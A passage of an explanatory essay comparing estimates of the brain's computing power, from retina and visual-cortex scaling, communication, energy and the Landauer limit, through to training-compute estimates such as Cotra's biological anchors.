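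Volume may also be the wrong basis for comparison. Moravec preferred it to neuron count because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. But 10⁹ calculations per second across the retina's 10⁸ neurons is 10 per neuron, while 10¹⁴ across the brain's 10¹¹ neurons is 1,000 per neuron. Scaling by volume therefore assumes that the average brain neuron does a hundred times as much as a retinal one. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built too differently to scale by volume, and would use the number of neurons instead. Depending on the basis, the multiplier ranges from 10³ to 10⁶, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

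The estimate also covers only part of what the retina does. Retinal circuits anticipate where a moving object is going, signal when an expected flash doesn't come, adjust to light levels that vary a billionfold over a day, and suppress vision while the eyes jump between points.

Newer models avoid having to list these functions. Researchers show natural images to a retina, record the spikes of its ganglion cells, and train a neural network to predict them. Carlsmith works out the cost of two such networks. One, built by Maheswaranathan and colleagues in 2019, predicts the responses of salamander cells with a correlation above 0.7, where the retina's own reliability is about 0.8. The other, built by Batty and colleagues in 2017, captures about 80 percent of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells. For a million ganglion cells, the salamander network would need about 10¹³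 FLOP/s and the primate one about 10¹⁴. Scaling these up to the brain gives far higher numbers than Moravec's:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the salamander network's 10¹³ | From the primate network's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
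| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

### Why the retina estimates disagree

The gap exists before any scaling. Moravec allows each ganglion cell ten updates a second at 100 calculations each, or 1,000 calculations a second. The primate network updates every 0.83 milliseconds, or about 1,200 times a second, and each update takes about 10⁵ FLOP. It therefore updates 120 times as often as Moravec's detectors and does 1,000 times as much computation per update. The salamander network also does about 1,000 times as much computation per update, but updates only ten times as often as Moravec's detectors.

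The more frequent updates follow from the choice of task. Predicting when a cell will spike takes much finer timing than reporting whether its patch contains an edge, and a machine that sees as well as a person may not need to reproduce the spikes at all. Moravec's estimate assumed very efficient programs that do the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons without imitating each one. Moravec said that 1,000 instructions a second was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

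The extra work at each update is harder to explain. Some of it presumably goes to the functions that Moravec left out, though Carlsmith finds it surprising that they would require four or five orders of magnitude more computation. Some of it comes from how the researchers built the networks. Most of the arithmetic happens in the first layer, which processes the image and can be shared by many cells. The salamander network needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict one cell and only 2.24 × 10¹⁰ to predict 2,500. Carlsmith divides by 2,500 to get 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, but says he has no clear way of choosing the number to divide by. Dividing by the 5 to 15 cells in a typical experiment gives about 2 × 10⁹ per cell, and the top of the range for the whole brain becomes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. For the primate network he assumes one network per cell, so any sharing between cells would lower that estimate.

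I expect most of these networks are larger than they need to be. EfficientNet-B2, a program that names the objects in photographs, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten colour images a second at 224 × 224 pixels. The salamander network uses twice that on a black-and-white patch of 50 × 50 pixels. Since an image classifier has to detect edges, it probably does a fair part of the retina's job and a lot more. The first network to imitate a single cortical neuron was also larger than necessary, since a better design later matched it with about a thousandth of the parameters.

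The networks also leave things out, so the true computing requirement could be higher. They were trained on a narrow range of images, ignore adaptation to light, and predict each cell separately, although correlations between cells may matter. Carlsmith counts the networks as weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Even a perfect estimate for the retina might not scale up accurately to the whole brain. The retina probably learns less than the cortex does, its cells have fewer connections, and its signals flow mostly in one direction. These differences could mean that reproducing it takes less computation than reproducing an average piece of brain. Moravec argued the opposite, that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into most neural tissue because vision matters so much to survival.

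### The visual cortex

The retina's signals pass to the visual cortex, at the back of the head, where the first stage is an area called V1. Carlsmith uses a program called EfficientNet-B2 as a stand-in for part of what happens there. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and its first five guesses include the right answer 95 percent of the time, about as often as a person's do on the same test. Each image takes about 10⁹ FLOP. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

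Image classifiers do seem to resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Networks trained only to label pictures develop units that respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in V1 do. Their internal activity also helps predict how real neurons fire. In a 2019 experiment on monkeys, Cadena and colleagues used one such network to predict 52 percent of the explainable variation in V1 firing.

The 52 percent is a share of only the variation in firing that the image explains. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons, and the image explained more than 15 percent of the variation in only about half of them. In that half, it explained about 28 percent on average. The network therefore accounts for about 7 percent of V1's activity (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.52). Some of the rest has little to do with labelling pictures. In mice, V1 activity also reflects the animal's own movements and its estimate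 of where it is in a virtual maze.

To get from the classifier to the brain, Carlsmith has to assume what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes to anything like image classification, and how much more computation the classifier would need to match a person outside the test. He takes V1 to hold 0.3 to 3 percent of the brain's neurons, and the visual cortex as a whole 1 to 10 percent.

| Case | Share of the visual cortex | Share of the brain | Extra computation for human-level vision | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
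|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 only | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

In the middle case, for example, 10¹⁰ × 100 = 10¹² FLOP/s, and dividing by 0.01 to 0.1 percent gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶.

The factor of 10 allows for the eye's higher resolution, since the optic nerve has about a million fibres and the classifier takes in only 150,000 numbers. The factor of 100 allows for the extra computation needed by BiT-L, a larger network that is more accurate on photographs unlike those it was trained on. The factor of 1,000 is, as Carlsmith admits, an arbitrary guess.

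The only measured quantity, 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, is the same in every row. From the lowest result to the highest, the extra computation rises 100-fold and the share of the brain falls about 300-fold. Together, these changes account for the entire 30,000-fold spread. Carlsmith pairs assumptions that both lower the estimate or both raise it. Combining the low case's share with the high case's factor of 1,000, or the high case's share with the factor of 10, gives results between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

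The totals also depend on the choice of program. EfficientDet-D7, which locates objects as well as naming them, takes 300 times as much computation per image. Using it would raise every row 300-fold, unless one also assumed that it does more of the cortex's work. Measuring shares by mass instead of by neuron count would lower the totals, because the cortex has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons but around 80 percent of its mass, so the visual cortex would count as a larger part of the brain.

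Carlsmith worries most that the share of the brain's work a machine reproduces may not be a meaningful quantity. He compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that this question has a right answer, even one as loose as "at least a millionth." He still finds weak evidence that the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from counting signals isn't far too low. An estimate well above 10¹⁷ requires assuming that the classifier does only about a thousandth of the work of a system that would cover 1 percent of V1.

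### Speech, translation and chess

Other authors have applied the method to language and hearing. The engineer Eric Drexler used two programs in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and Carlsmith sets out the calculations. Baidu's speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, needs about 10⁹ FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. If the same job takes at least 0.1 percent of the brain, the whole brain is equivalent to at most 10¹² FLOP/s. Google's translation system needs about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence a second. If that job takes 1 percent of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s. Kurzweil made a similar comparison in 2005 with a program by Lloyd Watts that locates sounds. It used 10¹¹ calculations a second for a job that Kurzweil assigned to 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives a total of 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

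AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes Drexler's conclusion that machines with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity". The shares of the brain assigned to each task are again guesses. A person listening to speech also follows the argument, notices the speaker's mood and thinks of a reply, and it is hard to separate this brain activity from the activity that recognizes the words. If a transcription program does only a tenth of what the matching part of the brain does, the estimate for the whole brain is ten times too low.

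The method also has a selection effect, because it works only for tasks that some existing program can do. Tasks that need more computing power than is available never enter the sample. Drexler would have had no program to compare with a brain function that required 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This biases the results downwards, even when several such comparisons agree.

Moravec used chess to check his retina-based estimate of human computing power. Chess computers reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of the power he estimated for a human brain. This fits the estimate if the champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But Moravec didn't measure that fraction and calls it only plausible, so the check is weak.

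Chess is a poor choice of task because brains did not evolve to be efficient at board games. The same is true of multiplication. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great deal of brain activity, while a computer does it in a single FLOP, so the functional method applied to mental arithmetic would rank the brain below a pocket calculator. Evolution strongly favored brains that were good at spotting predators and food, so vision is probably a fairer test, even though estimating the shares of the brain involved takes a lot of guesswork.

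### Estimates from communication

A computer also has to move information between its parts, and the brain's traffic may be easier to measure than its arithmetic. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, and it is fairly easy to work out how much information a spike contains. The supercomputer test mentioned earlier measures this kind of traffic in traversed edges, or links followed, per second (TEPS). AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives the sum behind the brain's score:

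1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The record at the time was 2.3 × 10¹³, held by the Sequoia supercomputer. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

The AI Impacts estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate, as Carlsmith and others do, so if the firing rate is ten times too high, both results are ten times too high. AI Impacts nevertheless describes its estimate as relatively independent of those based on computation. The only difference is the number of FLOP assigned to each spike reaching a synapse. AI Impacts uses 500 to 600, based on a ratio taken from supercomputers, while Carlsmith uses 1 to 100. AI Impacts says it hasn't investigated whether brains have a similar ratio.

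The TEPS figure is more useful without the conversion, as a rough minimum for the communication that a connection-by-connection simulation needs. Using it this way still assumes that following one edge is equivalent to transmitting one spike, and that the test network is enough like a brain. The test network averages 32 edges per point, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 connections per neuron. Its edges are also random, which makes them harder to follow than the brain's connections if more of the brain's are short and local. AI Impacts expects these differences to matter little.

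Paul Christiano's comparison of the brain with a V100 comes closer to being independent. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* explains his reasoning. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, each spike can occur at any of 1,000 moments, so it conveys log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits. Timing to the nearest microsecond would only double this. Christiano combined the 10 bits with estimates of the total length of the brain's wiring to get the byte rates given earlier, which are lower than the V100's.

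The step from there to a ceiling of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s rests on a guess about design. Christiano expects that a designer who needs both communication and arithmetic would divide resources fairly evenly between them, since extra arithmetic is of little use when the data can't arrive in time. If evolution found a very efficient way to compute, a machine with better communication might still match the brain's overall performance with less arithmetic.

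The comparison depends heavily on what counts as communication. If 10¹¹ neurons each send 10 bits a second, they send about 10¹¹ bytes a second, the same as Christiano's short-distance figure. This figure counts each spike once, however many synapses it reaches, while AI Impacts counts it at every synapse. A program that stores one byte for each synapse and reads it whenever a spike arrives has to read 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes a second, or 10 to 1,000 times what a V100 can read. Christiano puts traffic at this scale in a separate category of very short-distance communication, gives no number for it, and says that communication and computation are hard to tell apart there. So the comparison doesn't need a synapse count because it leaves out traffic at the synapses, but it still depends on the firing rate.

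Any estimate that borrows a ratio from computers also depends on which computers it uses. Christiano points out that older processors did less arithmetic for each byte they moved, so using them would give a much lower figure for the brain. Moravec made a similar argument using memory capacity, observing that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses matched the retina-based estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which Moravec took as support for that estimate. A Rubin GPU performs about 14,000 16-bit operations per second for each byte of its memory. With that ratio, the same number of synapses would imply 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

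## The brain's energy budget and the physical limits of computing

The brain's power consumption is easier to measure than its firing rate or its number of synapses. Carlsmith found that most estimates fall between 10 and 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for certain steps in a computation, in any machine. Dividing the brain's power by that minimum gives an upper limit on how many of those steps the brain can perform each second, and the calculation doesn't require a theory of how the brain thinks.

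### Where the 20 watts go

The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight and uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). In infants, its share of energy is closer to half. Brain cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that powers their work. A mental task often raises the brain's consumption by less than 5 percent, or under a watt, according to neurologist Marcus Raichle's *The restless brain* (2015).

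Even a silent neuron uses energy. Charged particles (ions) leak through its membrane, and molecular pumps push them back to maintain the resting potential, the voltage difference that makes a spike possible. During a spike, many more ions rush in along the axon, and the pumps must remove them. The spike also triggers currents in every neuron it reaches through a working synapse, and those neurons must then pump out ions too.

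Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated these costs for the human cortex by scaling up an earlier analysis of rat neurons. The cortex uses 44 percent of the brain's energy, or about 9 of the 20 watts:

| Use of energy | Share of the cortex's energy | Approximate watts |
|---|---|---|
| Resting potentials of neurons | 28% | 2.5 |
| Resting potentials of glia | 10% | 0.9 |
| Pumping out ions after spikes, in both the sending and receiving neurons | 13% | 1.1 |
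| Calcium movements and recycling of transmitter chemicals | under 2% | under 0.2 |
| Work unrelated to signalling, such as moving materials around the cell | about half | 4 |

Lennie's limit on firing rates, mentioned earlier, comes from the third row. A single spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, of which 2.2 billion go to pumping ions. Lennie divided the energy available for this by the cost of a spike and the number of cortical neurons:

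3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP per minute ÷ 60 ÷ (2.2 × 10⁹ ATP per spike × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons) = 0.16 spikes per neuron per second

A neuron taking part in a task fires much faster than this. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, even if all the others are silent. Lennie concluded that the cortex has to represent things with very few active neurons and shift energy between regions as tasks change, and suggested that this might be one reason people have to pay attention selectively.

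Researchers have since revised several of these energy estimates. The rat analysis based its estimate of the energy needed to send a spike down an axon on the squid's giant axon, and *Synapses*, a 2022 review, explains that vertebrate axons are more efficient. Another review, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, argues that the early budgets underestimated the energy synapses use by assuming that they release their chemicals too rarely. These corrections have opposite effects on the limit, and neither changes it much. If sending a spike down the axon took no energy, Lennie's average would rise to about 0.24 spikes per second. If every synapse released its chemicals every time a spike arrived, instead of half the time as Lennie assumed, the average would fall to about 0.1.

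The share of energy used for work unrelated to signalling matters more. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 25 percent for the cortex's grey matter, about half of Lennie's figure. If the energy freed by this lower estimate all went to spikes, it would allow about 0.45 spikes per second, still within the range of 0.1 to 1 that Carlsmith uses to count spikes through synapses.

### Sending signals and computing with them

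Much of this energy goes to moving signals rather than computing with them. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimated the two uses separately. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts the cortex's computation at 0.1 watts and its long-distance communication at 3.5 watts.

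The ratio depends heavily on what counts as computation. In an earlier analysis of a single neuron, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998 percent of the energy use to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to 1. The 0.1 watts is therefore not a direct measurement of the energy used for thinking, though communication uses more energy than computation under either definition.

Computer chips also use much more energy to move data than to compute with it. Adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules), while fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much, according to figures quoted in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026). The difference in power use between a brain and a computer therefore depends largely on how far each has to move its data.

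### Operations from energy

In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the brain's energy to estimate how many operations it performs. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, sets out the calculation. Many axons have an insulating sheath with regular gaps, called nodes of Ranvier, and a spike travels by jumping from one gap to the next. Merkle assumed that each jump costs 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules and that the brain has 10 watts to spend on them:

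10 watts ÷ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per jump = 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second

Merkle judged that the number of synaptic operations was about the same as the number of jumps, and arrived at a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. The step from jumps to operations is weak, because a jump only carries a signal a little further along an axon. The number of jumps therefore depends on how long the brain's axons are, and there is no obvious reason for it to match the number of synaptic events. Merkle's figure of 10 watts is also on the high side. If spikes use 13 percent of that, as in Lennie's budget, the number of jumps falls to about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is still well inside his range.

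The physicist Karlheinz Meier made a similar calculation, which Sandberg also reports. Meier assumed 10¹¹ neurons that each fire once a second, using 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike, and 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive one signal a second, using 10⁻¹⁴ joules per signal. Each group uses 10 watts, and the total of 20 leaves nothing for resting potentials or cell maintenance, so Meier must have assumed too many signals or too much energy per signal. But 10⁻¹⁴ joules is a useful rough figure for the energy needed to send one spike through one synapse. The Rubin data centre described earlier uses about seven times as much for one 4-bit operation, even at its peak rating.

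### The Landauer limit

Merkle and Meier relied on what the brain's signals actually cost. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum cost that applies to any machine. Erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

**minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2**

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy can't fall. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1. This halves the number of possible states, which lowers the computer's entropy by *k* ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, so *Q* must be at least *kT* ln 2.

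The brain sheds its heat into the blood and skull, at about 310 kelvins:

- 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 = 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit
- 20 watts ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules = 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Sandberg gives a higher limit, 1.6 × 10²², because he uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which is less than half the correct value.

The brain almost certainly erases far fewer bits than this. By Meier's estimate, one spike through a synapse uses more than three million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Levy and Calvert estimate that the cortex's computation uses 10⁸ times as much energy as the physical ideal. Sandberg estimated the number of erasures using a simple model of neurons in which each spike loses about one bit of information. At 10¹¹ spikes a second, the brain would have to dissipate only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts (after correcting his value of the limit), but it uses nearly 10¹¹ times as much.

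Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* describes a recent theory that gives a completely different result. In this theory, repeating voltage waves carry information, and the brain's predicted energy use is only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the chemistry. If a spike through a synapse uses as much energy as Meier's figure, it would have to erase more than two million bits to be 79 percent efficient.

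### From erased bits to FLOP/s

Carlsmith calls the attempt to turn this limit into a ceiling on computing power the limit method. The argument has four premises:

1. The brain uses at most 20 watts.
2. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain erases at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.
3. The smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, on average.
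4. One FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about such an operation, on average.

If all four are true, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. The ceiling would be lower if the brain's operations were like a computer's arithmetic, which erases many bits at a time. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, so it erases at least 8 unless the machine keeps a copy of an input. The steps in between erase more:

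| How a machine performs an 8-bit operation | Bits erased | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Erases only the surplus input | 8 | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Uses an efficient digital multiplier | 512 | 10¹⁹ |
| Uses about 3,000 transistors and erases one bit in each | 3,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The first two premises come from physics and measurement. The other two are assumptions about the brain that Landauer's principle doesn't support. Carlsmith returns to the brick bridge to explain the problem. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks must be enough to build another. If it is steel, we can infer very little from the amount of mortar about how many bricks would replace it. Similarly, reproducing a brain event that erases one bit might take a thousand FLOP.

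The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel told Carlsmith that they expected something like the third and fourth premises to be true. Kaplan's reason was that one can't do much with a single bit before erasing it. Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of discarding information. Trillions of photons enter the eye, but a person needs to know only whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right. Neurons also reset their voltage after each spike, which erases the information the old voltage carried. Carlsmith finds these arguments plausible but not decisive.

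The Landauer limit is a loose upper bound, but it rules out some of the highest estimates of how much the brain computes. Sandberg considers the possibility that each synapse does as much computation as the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. With 8,000 synapses per neuron, the limit allows each synapse about 8 million bit erasures a second, so a synapse that erased more than seven bits per operation would exceed it. The emulation roadmap estimated that simulating a brain down to its chemical concentrations might take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, but the brain can't be performing 10²⁵ bit-erasing operations a second. Kaplan compared the limit to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election, according to Open Philanthropy's notes. He still thought it a useful answer to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain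 computes.

### Computing without erasing

The third premise could be false, because a computation doesn't have to erase anything. An operation is logically reversible if its output determines its input. Multiplication becomes reversible if the machine keeps one of the two numbers alongside the answer. In principle, any computation can be built from reversible steps. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the steps backwards, which clears its memory without erasing information. Carlsmith understands the extra time and circuitry to be fairly manageable. A reversible brain could therefore perform far more than 7 × 10²¹ operations a second on 20 watts.

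Some physicists doubt that reversible computing would save any energy in practice. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that statistical physicists now consider it unworkable. The hardware would also have to lose almost no energy to friction, electrical resistance or anything else. Michael Frank, who works on such machines, says they would be far more advanced than today's best devices.

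Given this difficulty, a better third premise is that the smallest useful operation in the brain *dissipates* at least as much energy as erasing one bit would. This can be true even if the brain's logic is reversible, as long as its machinery is wasteful, and there is good evidence that it is. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) gives the example of chemical gradients in which billions of molecules carry about five bits. Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation came anywhere near the Landauer limit.

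Frank was less sure, and thought that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible. Paul Christiano noted that if evolution had found reversible mechanisms early, brains might have relied on them from the start. Carlsmith sides with most of his experts, and thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than the limit method suggests. But the version of the argument he finds persuasive depends on how wasteful cells are, and Landauer's principle alone doesn't set an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed.

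### Is the brain close to the practical limit?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has put the gap between the brain's energy use and the theoretical minimum at about six orders of magnitude, which might eventually allow machines about a million times as efficient as the brain. Jacob Cannell, who raised the objection about GPUs and silent synapses, argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the usable gap is far smaller, and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for a machine of its size. If he is right, chips will match the brain's efficiency only when they have little room left to improve.

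Cannell argues that a switch operating near the Landauer limit, the textbook minimum energy of about 0.02 electronvolts, gives the wrong result 49 percent of the time. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.) At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate falls to 1 percent, and at 1 electronvolt a whole GPU would make about two errors a month. He concludes that useful bits need 5 to 50 times the minimum energy.

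He then applies this price to wires. He treats a wire as a chain of tiny switches, each about a nanometre long, that do nothing except pass a bit along. If each one dissipates about an electronvolt, moving a bit costs about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. Cannell takes the average data rate in the brain's wiring to be 10 bits a second and arrives at a total of about 1 watt, which implies about a million kilometres of wire:

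10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre = 1 watt

Both the axon length and the total power are reasonable. Lennie's figures imply nearly two million kilometres of axon in the cortex alone, and Levy and Calvert's 3.5 watts for long-distance communication is only a few times higher than Cannell's minimum.

Cannell's minimum for synapses is similar. He assumes that the larger synapses perform analog multiplication at about 8-bit precision, with the size of a current representing a number. Random variation makes small currents imprecise, so 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles. If each particle takes 0.1 electronvolts, the brain's synapses would need between 0.1 and 1 watt in total. Adding the wires brings the minimum to 1 or 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he assumes the brain uses.

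A smaller brain would use less energy on its shorter wires, but it would have less surface through which to lose heat. A faster brain would use power in proportion to its speed, and Cannell estimates that an equally efficient machine running a thousand times as fast as the brain would need 10 kilowatts. The brain also saves energy by storing its synaptic weights where it uses them. Cannell estimates that a GPU with as many weights as the brain, fetching them 100 times a second from memory three centimetres away, would use 300 kilowatts to move the data.

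### The disputed premises

The most direct reply is *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous author DaemonicSigil. DaemonicSigil accepts that a bit needs a lot of energy to hold its state reliably, but argues that a machine erasing the bit can in principle recover all of that energy except *kT* ln 2. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and superconducting wires already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

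Cannell answered that conventional computers, like brains, lose all the energy of each bit, and that recovering it would require a reversible computer. He considers optical links too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, and superconducting links impractical. But he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" when he means the kinds of machines people now know how to build.

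Cannell's energy figure is not a true minimum, though, even for ordinary copper wire. A 10-gigabit Ethernet link can send data 100 metres using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is a few times 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, at least 20 times less than his figure for reliable signals. The comparison shows that the energy use comes from how engineers build and drive the wires, but it doesn't show that short connections could use equally little, because a long cable differs from the dense wiring inside a chip or a brain.

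The two sides also disagree about how much energy multiplication needs. Cannell's analog synapse needs about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication, while DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital multiplier at 0.32 electronvolts, assuming it erases only its inputs and does everything else reversibly. A conventional design with 512 erasures would need about 10 electronvolts at the Landauer limit. If 3,000 transistors each lost one electronvolt, the total would be 3,000, before counting any wires. The gap between 0.32 and 6,000 therefore comes almost entirely from assumptions about engineering.

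The premise about synapses is also open to doubt. One commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 discussion of the essay, pointed out that a synapse uses about 10,000 transmitter molecules to pass on a spike, and that cells then have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes. The commenter questioned how this could be within a factor of ten, or even a thousand, of the limit. Cannell replied that besides passing on a bit, a synapse stores a weight, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it with experience, and that doing this precisely in analog form takes many particles.

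That answer depends on the 8-bit figure. In Cannell's model, each additional bit of precision takes about four times as many particles, so a synapse with five bits needs about a sixty-fourth as many as one with eight. Cannell's sources for the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, give a mean of about five bits, in line with the estimates cited earlier. He expects a minority of very precise synapses to account for most of the energy, which could be true, but nobody has measured how many such synapses the brain has.

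Another commenter thought the dispute mattered little in practice. A computer that matched a person's abilities but used a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, and its electricity would still cost much less per hour than the local minimum wage. Cannell largely agreed, but added that energy efficiency is extremely important for robots.

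## The compute needed to train a human-level system

The figures so far are for running a finished system. Training one usually takes far more, because it means running the network over and over. GPT-3, which the AI company OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A network of this kind needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token when it runs, and about 6 when it trains:

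- running: 2 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ = 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token
- training: 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ tokens = 3 × 10²³ FLOP

Training GPT-3 took as much computation as using it to generate about 900 billion tokens. Estimating training compute from the brain's FLOP/s also requires an assumption about how much experience a machine needs, and the brain-based estimates differ mainly in that assumption.

### A lifetime of brain activity

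The simplest assumption is that a machine needs as much experience as a person. The brain learns while it runs, so its training compute is its computing rate multiplied by the time it spends learning. With Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Multiplying Carlsmith's full range for the brain's computation, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, by a billion seconds (about 32 years) gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting only the first 20 years would lower the total by about a third, which is small compared with the width of that range.

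GPT-3 was trained with about a third of the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP and was nowhere near human level. One reason is that people learn from far less data. A child hears something like 100 million words by adolescence, while GPT-3 was trained on 3,000 times as many tokens. A baby also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the lifetime figure doesn't include the computation evolution needed to do this. The figure is a fair estimate for a machine that learns as efficiently as a child, but nobody knew how to build one.

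### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that treated the lifetime figure as one of several "biological anchors". Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is close to AGI but not identical. The table shows the anchors and the weight Cotra gave each. The calculations use round numbers close to Cotra's rather than the report's exact medians.

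| Anchor | Sum in round numbers | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 30 s × 10¹⁵ examples | 3 × 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 8 hours × 10¹⁵ examples | 3 × 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 1 year × 10¹⁵ examples | 3 × 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 1 year × 10¹⁰ examples | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
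| Evolution | 10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The three neural network anchors use biology only to estimate the size of the system. Cotra assumed a network that runs at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the central brain figure, because engineers would probably design something less efficient than a brain. She estimated the number of training examples from experience with machine learning, where larger networks need more data.

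The horizon is how long the network has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word but could be years for running a company, in which case each training example requires years of computation. Lengthening the horizon from 30 seconds to a year multiplies the total training compute by about a million.

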